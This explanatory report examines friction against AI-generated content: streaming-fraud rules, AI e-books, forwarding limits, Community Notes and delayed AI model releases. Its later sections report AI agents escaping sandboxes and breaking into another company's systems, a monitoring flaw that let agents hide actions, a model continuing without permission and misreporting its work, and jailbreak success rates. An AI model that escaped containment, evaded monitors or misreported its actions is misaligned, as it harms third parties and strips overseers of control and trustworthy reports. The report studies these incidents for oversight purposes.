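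Excluding AI tracks from recommendations probably does more than labeling them, because it doesn't require listeners to notice anything. Deezer excluded more than 42 million AI tracks between January 2025 and August 2026, according to its *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). But AI music's share of streams rose from 0.5% in late 2025 to between 1% and 3% in 2026. Fraud might explain the whole rise if the 2026 share was 1%. With 70% of plays fraudulent, 0.5% of streams leaves 0.15% for real listeners, and with 85% fraudulent, 1% leaves the same 0.15%. At 3%, with 85% fraudulent, real listeners' share would have tripled. Bots don't need recommendations to find a song, so excluding AI tracks can hold down real listening without stopping fraud.

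Spotify says it removed more than 50 million slop and spam tracks from recommendations in 2026 and then saw a "marked decrease" in complaints about them. This is some evidence that the removals helped, but Spotify didn't say how large the decrease was, and complaints would also fall if listeners gave up on reporting the tracks.

Withholding royalties directly targets fraud. Deezer excludes plays it judges fraudulent before it divides the royalty pool, so detected fraud earns nothing. Uploads still grew ninefold, much as reports to curl kept coming after the project stopped paying for them. One likely reason is that distributors deliver songs to many services at once. An uploader who earns nothing on Deezer may still earn something elsewhere, and removing Deezer from the list would save almost nothing.

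Spotify's threshold of 1,000 plays makes it harder to spread fake plays thinly. The fraudster in the example above gave 100,000 songs 20 plays each, and on Spotify none of them would earn anything. To be paid for two million plays, he would have to concentrate them on at most 2,000 songs, where they would be easier to notice. The rule doesn't require a detector or any judgement about how anyone made a song. It also takes money from honest musicians with small audiences, but at half a cent per play they lose less than $5 per song.

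Services disagree about whether to pay for AI music that people really listen to. Tidal pays no royalties for tracks made entirely by AI, and Bandcamp largely forbids them. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters that if users want to listen to such music, it should earn money. Paying nothing would do more to discourage mass uploads, but a detector's mistake could then cost a human musician all their income from a song. A musician wrongly flagged by Deezer still gets paid for real plays but loses recommendations, which may also reduce their income.

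Some platforms go further and delete tracks. Spotify says it has removed more than 75 million spam tracks, but Engadget points out that it gave the same number in September 2025, so outsiders can't tell how many it has removed since. Deezer announced in July 2026 that it would delete AI tracks that were used for fraud or hadn't been played for six months. Removing unplayed tracks shrinks the catalogue but has almost no effect on royalties, since those tracks weren't earning any.

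### Three times as many books

Book buyers normally pay for a particular title, so a book that nobody wants takes no money from a shared pool. Fraud is therefore less of a problem, which makes the book market a better test of whether audiences can cope with abundance.

The number of new e-books on Amazon rose from about 120,000 a month in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. The increase came mainly from self-publishing. US copyright registrations for books and similar works barely changed between 2020 and 2024, and the number of new ISBNs, the standard identifiers for published books, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024. These figures show no sign that publishers released many more books, though publishers may have received many more manuscripts.

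The economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel studied what readers got from the additional books. In the first version of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026), they drew a sample of more than 333,000 e-books to represent the ten million that Amazon offered from 2020 to 2025. They also collected all 479,000 e-books released in eight smaller categories since 2008, which let them follow authors' careers.

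Amazon doesn't publish sales, so the study used the number of people who had rated each book. Older books have had longer to collect ratings, so the study counted ratings twice, about a month apart, and used the change to make books of different ages comparable. It then checked whether quality, measured this way, changed more in categories where the number of new books had grown fastest.

Average quality fell, but that doesn't by itself mean readers were worse off, because they don't choose books at random. If the number of new books doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 and the mix of quality stays the same, the book that used to rank 100th now ranks about 200th, so the new 100th-best book is better than the old one. If quality falls as the number grows, the new 100th-best book could be better or worse. In the first version of the study, the top 100 books per category each month were about as good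 as before, while the next thousand were better.

The latest version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), reports that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI-generated text. These books had fewer readers, and their growing share explains the fall in average use. Most of the difference in readership reflects who uses AI, which suggests that many of these authors would have had few readers anyway. Authors who were already active kept up their output of books without AI and published more books overall than before.

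To estimate the gain to buyers, the researchers used a model of how people choose between products. In its simplest form, a reader's benefit is proportional to

ln(1 + S)

where S adds up the appeal of all available books. Suppose S is 1 at first, and AI then adds two new books for every existing one. If the new books were as appealing as the old, S would rise to 3 and the benefit would double. If each had only 2% of the appeal of an old one, S would rise to 1.04 and the benefit would grow by about 3%. The researchers' own version also allows for some books being closer substitutes than others.

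Reimers and Waldfogel's estimate of how much AI raises the benefit buyers get from books has come down a lot. In January 2026 they wrote that AI could eventually raise it by a quarter to a half. A later version of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, put the gain at 7% in 2025, according to the EconPapers summary. The latest version gives the increase from AI books just as "only modestly". The first figure was for the long run and the second for a single year, so they don't necessarily contradict each other, but the latest wording gives little support for expecting a large gain.

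Even a modest estimate of the gain may be too high. In a model like this, another book can never make a reader worse off, because ignoring it takes no time or effort. Real readers spend time looking through poor books and sometimes buy one by mistake. The calculation also covers only buyers, so it leaves out any income that other authors lose.

Those losses could be considerable. Buyers can gain a little from more choice while many human authors earn less. A second study, described by Krass for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, concludes that AI books took revenue and top sales ranks from other books through "sheer volume" rather than quality. But Reimers and Waldfogel found no decline in the quality of the top 100 books, so the two studies may disagree about how far AI books have affected the top of the market.

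Limiting how many books one account may publish would probably do little to reduce the total. At 300,000 a month, about 10,000 new e-books appear each day. Even with a limit of one book per day, 10,000 accounts could maintain that volume, and each author could publish 365 books a year. A limit that affected ordinary AI-assisted authors would have to be monthly or yearly. Like any per-account limit, it would also need identity checks.

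### Rules for AI-generated posts

Social media platforms pay creators too, and their recommendations determine much of what people see. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) studied the published rules of 40 popular platforms between April and June 2025. Just over two thirds had rules that explicitly covered AI-generated content. Most of these dealt with disclosure or with posts that already broke other rules, and fewer restricted how much money people could make from AI content.

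By August 2026 more platforms had begun to limit rewards and reach, according to a list by Social Media Today.

| Platform | Measure | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Limits earnings from AI copies of other creators' work | Recognising the copy |
| X | Limits earnings from AI deepfakes | Recognising the deepfake |
| Snapchat | Stops recommending wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its video feed | Detecting AI video |
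| Pinterest | Lets users reduce the AI content in their feeds | Detection, and users changing a setting |
| LinkedIn | Lets users report low-quality AI comments | Users' time |

Social Media Today gives no measured results for any of them. Snapchat's rule resembles Deezer's and probably has the best chance of reducing what people see, since it requires no effort from users. Limits on earnings should discourage people who post for a share of advertising money but won't affect those who post to sell a product or spread propaganda. LinkedIn's measure, like takedown, leaves the checking to the people affected.

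## Forwarding limits and prompts before sharing

A platform can also slow down the sharing of content without restricting its production. A false rumour does little harm if nobody passes it on, however easily an AI system wrote it. Forwarding limits have one of the longest records among frictions on online content. WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app, introduced its first limit in 2018, before chatbots could write convincing rumours in bulk.

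By July 2018, mobs in India had killed people because of rumours about child abductors spread on WhatsApp. On 19 July, the Indian government warned that it might sue the company, according to Fortune (2018). The same day, WhatsApp announced a test of forwarding limits, which it later tightened twice.

| Start | Limit | Effect, according to WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|
| July 2018 (test) | 20 chats at once, or five in India | Forwards "significantly reduced" |
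| January 2019 | Five chats at once for everyone | Total forwards down 25% (WhatsApp does not say whether this includes the test) |
| April 2020 | One chat at a time for messages that people had already forwarded many times | Such messages down almost 70% |

The first two limits come from WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018) and Fortune (2019). WhatsApp gave the 25% figure when it announced the third limit, and 9to5Google (2020) quotes its statement about the 70% fall within three weeks. Both percentages are WhatsApp's own, given without the underlying counts. The limit itself may also account for part of the 70% fall. If everyone who forwarded such a message used to pick five chats and now picked one, forwards would fall by 80% even if just as many people wanted to pass it on.

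A drop in forwards doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people believe false claims, because someone can believe a message without forwarding it, or hear the rumour elsewhere. The limits also apply to true messages, so if true and false forwards both fall by 70%, false ones still make up the same share of the forwards people receive. Forward counts also miss some sharing. Poynter (2018) reported that people in Brazil saved pictures to their phones and sent them as new messages, which removed the "forwarded" label. WhatsApp can't check how much of the drop came from false messages, because its encryption prevents it from reading them.

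### How far a limit slows a rumour

The most detailed outside evidence is a simulation by de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* They joined 6,470 public groups for political discussion in Brazil, India and Indonesia and collected posts from 60 days before each country's election until 15 days after it. People usually share pictures unaltered, so software could recognise the same picture in different groups. Of the pictures that spread, 80% lasted no more than two days, but some kept reappearing for over two months.

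The researchers linked groups that had a member in common and ran an epidemic model on the resulting network. In the model, a user becomes exposed when a message arrives in one of their groups and infected when they pass it on. The researchers varied how readily users shared the message and limited each user to sending it to five, 20 or 256 groups, the last being WhatsApp's original limit.

The limits slowed the spread about tenfold according to the paper's results, although its conclusion gives "up to two orders of magnitude" for a limit of five compared with 256. When the model used the intervals between real posts in the Indian groups, a message still reached 60% of users in those groups within 200 minutes, even with a limit of five. A group can hold 256 people, so five forwards can reach 1,280, and in all three countries the average distance between two connected groups was only about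 three steps.

A simpler calculation shows why the same limit can end one rumour and barely delay another. Suppose each chat that receives a message passes it on to an average of 1.2 new chats, and a limit cuts this by 25%, to 0.9. Each round is then smaller than the last, and the message dies out after reaching about ten chats. If a more alarming message passes to an average of three new chats, the same 25% cut reduces this to 2.25, so each round is still larger than the last. The message reaches about 3,300 new chats in the tenth round instead of 59,000, but it passes 59,000 in the fourteenth.

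That delay helps if somebody uses the time to intervene. De Freitas Melo and colleagues suggest that WhatsApp could temporarily disable forwarding for suspect users and content, but someone would first have to identify them. Their simulation covers only public groups, where most members are strangers, and it predates the one-chat limit.

### Twitter's two prompts

In 2020 Twitter (now X) tested a prompt for people about to retweet an article they hadn't opened in the app. It warned them that headlines don't tell the full story. According to TechRadar's *Twitter prompt for making people read articles before re-tweeting is effective*, Twitter said that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and that the number who opened an article before retweeting rose by 33%. Without a starting level, the 33% could mean a rise from 30% of retweeters to 40%, or from 3% to 4%. Some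 people decided not to retweet after opening the article, but Twitter didn't say how many. More clicks may not mean that people read more or shared fewer false articles.

Before the US election that November, Twitter also began inviting people who pressed retweet to add a comment, which turns a retweet into a quote tweet. Twitter (2020) reported that retweets fell by 23%, quote tweets rose by 26%, and the two together fell by 20%. By these figures, quote tweets had been only about 6% of the total, so for every 1,000 shares before the change, there were about 216 fewer retweets and 16 more quote tweets after it.

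Twitter withdrew this prompt on 16 December because it saw little sign of the more thoughtful sharing it had hoped for. Of the additional quote tweets, 45% contained a single word and 70% had fewer than 25 characters. By the estimate above, that leaves about five longer comments per 1,000 shares. The prompt seems to have worked much better at slowing sharing in general. Twitter said this also slowed misleading posts, but it gave no separate figure for them, and several other changes it made around the election could have affected sharing.

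One of those changes ran into the limits of human review. Twitter required its staff to add a description, post or article before a topic could appear in people's personalised lists of trends. Users reported fewer problems, but Twitter could show far fewer topics, so it dropped the requirement.

Psychologists have also run randomised experiments on accuracy prompts, which ask people to consider whether a headline is true before they decide what to share. In these experiments, the prompts generally make people modestly less willing to share false headlines, though some replications have found a smaller effect than the original work. Many of the experiments measure only what people say they would share, which may differ from what they actually share in a busy feed.

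### Accounts that ignore prompts

These prompts only work if a person is looking at the screen. A program that posts through a platform's software interface bypasses them, and an AI agent using the ordinary app can dismiss them. A forwarding limit does apply to automated accounts, but a program can repeat the forwarding quickly. If sending a message to one chat takes a person ten seconds and a program one second, reaching 256 chats takes the person 43 minutes and the program just over four.

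De Freitas Melo and colleagues found more automated, spam-like behaviour in the Indian groups than in the Brazilian and Indonesian ones. In the Indian groups, more than half of the reposts of a picture came within ten minutes of the previous post, compared with a fifth in the other two countries.

Friction aimed at people can still slow automated content, because a rumour planted by bots usually needs people to share it in private chats with family and friends. This friction does much less when automated accounts can produce the reward themselves, as fake listeners do on streaming services.

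### Community Notes and the first six hours

In X's Community Notes programme, volunteers use whatever time they have to correct misleading posts. One volunteer writes a short note adding context to a post, and others rate it. X shows the note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This makes it harder for one political side to control the notes, but collecting the ratings takes time.

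Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, studied 237,677 posts from October 2022 to June 2024. When a note appeared, it came a median of 18.1 hours after the post. By then most of the sharing was over, since these posts took an average of only 6.25 hours to get half of the reposts they received in their first 36 hours. Other estimates of the median delay are slightly shorter, at 14.3 hours in *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (2024) and 15.3 hours in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025).

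For posts about health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before someone wrote the first note and another 7.2 hours before the ratings produced a verdict. In that sample, 87.9% of notes never received enough ratings for a verdict, so the public never saw them.

Notes work fairly well once they appear. Chuai and colleagues estimate that a note reduced later reposts by 62%, but total reposts, including those made before the note, by only 15.3%. Using posts from spring 2023, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimate reductions of 46.1% and 11.6%, respectively, in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. Chuai and colleagues' estimates for those same months are between 46% and 55%, so the studies largely agree.

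In both studies, the total reduction in reposts is about a quarter of the reduction after the note appeared. This implies that even a note that ended all further sharing would have prevented only about a quarter of the reposts, because the rest had already happened. Chuai and colleagues estimate that the notes would have prevented 53.1% of reposts if every note had appeared two hours after the post.

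Slaughter and colleagues also compared faster and slower notes.

| Time from post to note | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall in all reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Posts that get a note quickly may differ from the rest in other ways, so speed might not explain the whole pattern. Very late notes may draw attention to old posts. In the slowest group, views after the note grew 13.6% more than expected without it.

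Fewer reposts don't necessarily mean less belief here either. Slaughter and colleagues warn that people may only have become less willing to show support in public. They also found that notes reduced total views by just 5.5%, so most people who would have seen a misleading post still saw it, many of them before it had a note. X's internal analysis provides some evidence on belief. It found that people were less likely to agree with a misleading post when they saw a note with it.

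### When AI writes the notes

In September 2025, X began letting AI systems propose Community Notes. Volunteers still decide which notes the public sees, so AI directly speeds up only the writing. An early count in Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. Eight bots later accounted for half, according to Indicator. It objects that a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers now has much of the power the program was supposed to give ordinary users.

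Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the largest AI writer, which they built as members of X's notes team. In June 2026, it wrote 52% of the notes that X displayed. The number of notes displayed per day, from people and AI together, rose 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

If X's AI writer still had a 52% share in September, it supplied about 97 of every 186 displayed notes, and everyone else supplied 89, down from 100 a year earlier. AI therefore seems to have added many more notes than it displaced. The drop from 100 to 89 could mean that volunteers gave up when a bot wrote a note first, but the number of people writing notes was already shrinking, with Indicator reporting an 8.4% fall in monthly authors.

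Li and Bakker (2026) provide the best independent evidence on the quality of AI-written notes in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. They ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about ten percentage points higher. The advantage was smaller among raters with stronger political leanings, especially on the right, and little or none on posts about AI-generated content.

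But X displayed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. At the time, AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came first. Earlier notes collect more ratings, and the scoring system holds back notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher on average, at 0.21 against 0.18. However, raters judge a note's helpfulness, which is not quite the same as its accuracy.

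AI writers with a good record now see posts sooner. In June 2026, the largest feed open to them delivered posts at a median age of about three hours, and a tenth of the posts arrived within nine minutes of being published. X's writer submitted the first surviving note on 60% of the posts where it and another writer both proposed one. Miller and colleagues don't report a new figure for the time from post to displayed note. If the ratings still take seven hours, as they did for health posts, a post that reaches a writer after three hours would display a note about ten hours after it was published. That would be much sooner than 18 hours, but half of the reposts would already have happened.

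Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026) argue in *Community Notes Across Platforms* that faster writing therefore leaves rating as the main bottleneck. A note effectively needs ten ratings before X can display it, and 54% of the notes still awaiting a verdict have fewer. X also uses Grok to draft notes, which volunteers improve through ratings and suggestions, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), but this takes more of the volunteers' time.

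X protects that time by capping how many notes an AI writer can submit, based on their quality. A new AI writer first submits 50 trial notes, which software checks for broken links, abuse and opinion. Its daily quota then depends on its hit rate, which is the share of its recent notes that raters found helpful minus the share they found unhelpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Human writers average a hit rate of about 1.4%.

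This is close to the graduated limit that arXiv could offer authors with a good record. The quota gives AI writers a strong reason to filter their own work. X's writer, for example, deletes notes after as few as three ratings if they seem likely to fail. In June it produced 41% of all proposed notes but used only 22% of the ratings. However, a writer earns its quota by predicting what raters will agree on, so it has less reason to tackle a harmful claim that divides them.

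Volunteers could also save time by reusing notes. Of 340 claims that had received notes on X, Arora and colleagues found 140 on Bluesky, a rival network, in 916 posts. For 48% of those posts, a helpful note already existed when the post appeared, so the correction could have been immediate. But their software was right only 72.6% of the time when it chose which posts should get a note, so more than a quarter of its notes would have landed on the wrong post unless a person checked them first.

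### Friction that ignores content

WhatsApp's limits depend on how people forward a message, regardless of its content. The company has little choice, since it can't read the messages, but ignoring content also makes the limits easier to defend on free-speech grounds. Nobody has to decide what is true, and the limits apply equally to a government's supporters and its critics. The removal deadline for intimate images, by contrast, requires someone to judge each picture.

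In the United States, the constitutional right to free speech restricts governments, so WhatsApp may set whatever limits it likes on its own app, but a law requiring such limits would have to survive in court. Courts are strictest with laws that single out speech for its content. They are more willing to accept neutral rules about the time, place and manner of speech, such as a limit on loudspeakers at night. Such a rule must serve a significant public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary, and leave people other good ways to communicate. Frischmann and Benesch argue that lawmakers could design friction to fit this category.

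A one-chat limit fits it fairly well, because people can still send a message to as many chats as they like, one at a time. But it also slows useful messages. When WhatsApp introduced the limit early in the pandemic, it acknowledged that people were forwarding helpful information and organising public support for health workers. The limit is also harder on people who depend on forwarding to be heard than on a politician with a television audience. A government could use a neutral rule to weaken its opponents, for instance by imposing it just before a protest.

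A government defending such a law would also need evidence that it serves its purpose. If the purpose were to reduce false belief, the WhatsApp and Twitter figures would be of limited help, because they measure forwards, clicks and retweets.

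## Delayed release of AI models

Forwarding limits act on content that already exists, but a developer can act earlier by holding back the AI model that would produce it. X restricted Grok only after Grok had posted millions of pictures. In 2019, the AI company OpenAI tried restricting a model first and releasing it later.

### GPT-2, the first staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could turn a few opening words into paragraphs of plausible text. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading news, spam and abuse, so at first it released only a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

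Meanwhile, OpenAI gave outside researchers access to the larger versions. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. By this measure, the full model, which was held back in the last stage, was only slightly more credible than the version people could already download in August.

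A group at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and found that it could produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI looked for real misuse of the versions it had released and found no strong evidence of it. Perhaps the fears were exaggerated, or the smaller versions were too weak to be worth misusing, or nobody noticed the misuse.

OpenAI also built a detector, which was right about 95% of the time on text from the full model. OpenAI considered this too inaccurate to use alone. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 posts are machine-written and the detector misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 human ones, so about five in six flags would be wrong, and someone would have to separate them from the correct ones.

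On 22 August 2019, two researchers from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replication of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI withheld its own version for another eleven weeks, although people could already get the replication.

OpenAI alone decided when to end the delay, but outsiders could check its reasoning unusually well. Its partners had early access to the larger models, and from November anyone could run the full model and repeat the tests. OpenAI's recent models run only on computers that it or its business partners control.

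### OpenAI's delays in 2026

By 2026 the main worry had moved from mass-produced text to hacking, and OpenAI was delaying training as well as release.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Holds back some work on GPT-6 Astra, which it has not yet released |
| 18 August | Announces that it paused some training for two weeks and is still holding back its largest planned run |
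| 28 August | Restarts that run |
| 3 September | Begins to release GPT-6 Astra, with restricted cyber features |
| 20 September | Pauses training of its most capable models for 11 days |
| 28 September | Shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October |
| 17 November | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI's safety rules require it to slow down if a model may have reached the level it calls "critical" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Such a model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level.

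A second cause of the two-week training pause was an incident in July, when AI agents in one of OpenAI's tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into another company's systems. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results.

OpenAI used the time to isolate its training environments more strictly and to monitor more of what its models did. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which simple detectors check every word fragment a model produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems to investigate. Staff receive an urgent alert only when a critical security boundary has likely been breached. They are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about 20% as much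 computing power as the activity it monitors.

This design lets software handle the volume and leaves people the few cases that matter most, but it still depends on people acting quickly. In September, another model bypassed its network restrictions during training. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the 30-minute rule applied to that alert, OpenAI missed it by a wide margin.

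Astra also became harder to misuse. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Software can make ten attempts in minutes, so filters and account monitoring matter at least as much as the model's refusals.

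Outsiders saw only part of this work. Two nonprofits that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring system. But they assessed the system as it was on or before 21 July and did not verify OpenAI's repairs, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

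OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date", meaning the one most likely to do what people intend. In an OpenAI test built around tempting shortcuts, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation, Mint reports. Both results can be true, because the tests differ. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

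OpenAI did not need outside approval to end the delay. It restarted its largest run once its new security requirements were in place, and on 1 September it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. According to Semafor, the model went first to businesses so that they could fix vulnerabilities. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. The hold lasted 27 days, from 7 August to the first release.

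The September pause was shorter, at 11 days. OpenAI had AI agents attack its own research environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited connection. OpenAI patched the flaws and now trains its most capable models without internet access. It told the affected software suppliers, who can at least check their own products. Training resumed on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and OpenAI publicly described the tests and repairs about three weeks later.

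### A model that OpenAI did not release

GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at persisting with difficult tasks, but it sometimes carried on without permission or misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. A model that gives up less easily is more useful, but it may also be more likely to work around a restriction it should obey.

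OpenAI said it would investigate the cause and keep improving the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra. This is the company's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, and OpenAI responded by widening its monitoring and tightening its filters, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Such measures can catch a model that oversteps its instructions but don't make it less likely to do so. The most direct evidence that OpenAI fixed the problem would be for someone outside the company to compare GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed.

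Competition may have influenced when OpenAI released GPT-6.2. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken it on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it on a broad index of ability, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). The new model also came out days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while OpenAI was raising money, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes. These pressures don't show that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 too early, but they are a reason to want an opinion from outside the company.

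### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In one case a government imposed the delay. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

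*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) explains that the government acted on national security grounds because it feared hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or bypass their safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an attack.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disagreed that this justified a recall and argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the suspension didn't keep any dangerous ability from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but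 the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders can't easily compare the two arguments.

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. That assessment supports the new safeguards but also raises the question of whether the old ones were weak enough to justify a suspension.

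The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Unlike OpenAI's delays, this delay gave an outside body the power to keep a model off the market and a chance to test the fix. But Anthropic had no published standard to meet. It says governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts, and it has promised them earlier access to new models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

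### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers usually receive a model shortly before release, and the developer decides what else they see. AISI could not properly test the final safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text of METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it.

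In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this. These evaluators could watch training as it happens and question staff about their decisions. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that on 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

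Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. The two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

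OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI blogger Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised.

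These terms let Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions. They are better than those of the summer pilot, when METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from their public summary. But evaluators also need employees who feel free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

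Embedded evaluators face the same shortage of time as other reviewers. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after it signed the agreements, too soon for the new assessments to inform the release. Eleven weeks separated GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI had planned another release in between. At that pace, a four-month assessment of a model would end after its successor was released. Evaluators could keep up better by studying the training process and monitoring system that successive models share, which is much of what OpenAI has asked these four to do.

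By early December 2026, both companies had named evaluators, but the work was at an early stage and the companies still set its terms. More access won't solve every problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from test results about how a model behaves outside the test.

### How long a delay can help

A developer that delays a release withholds the capability only until someone else offers it. If the developer waits D months after finishing a model and its nearest rival is g months behind, the delay gains D or g months, whichever is shorter. In August, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of the need to prepare for similar development outside the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

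Among rival models, open ones matter most for misuse because anyone can download them and run them without the developer's filters. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The table counts months from the day the developer could have released its model.

| | Two-month delay | Eight-month delay |
|---|---|---|
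| Developer releases its model | Month 2 | Month 8 |
| Comparable open model appears | Month 4 | Month 4 |
| Time before the public can get the capability anywhere | 2 months | 4 months |
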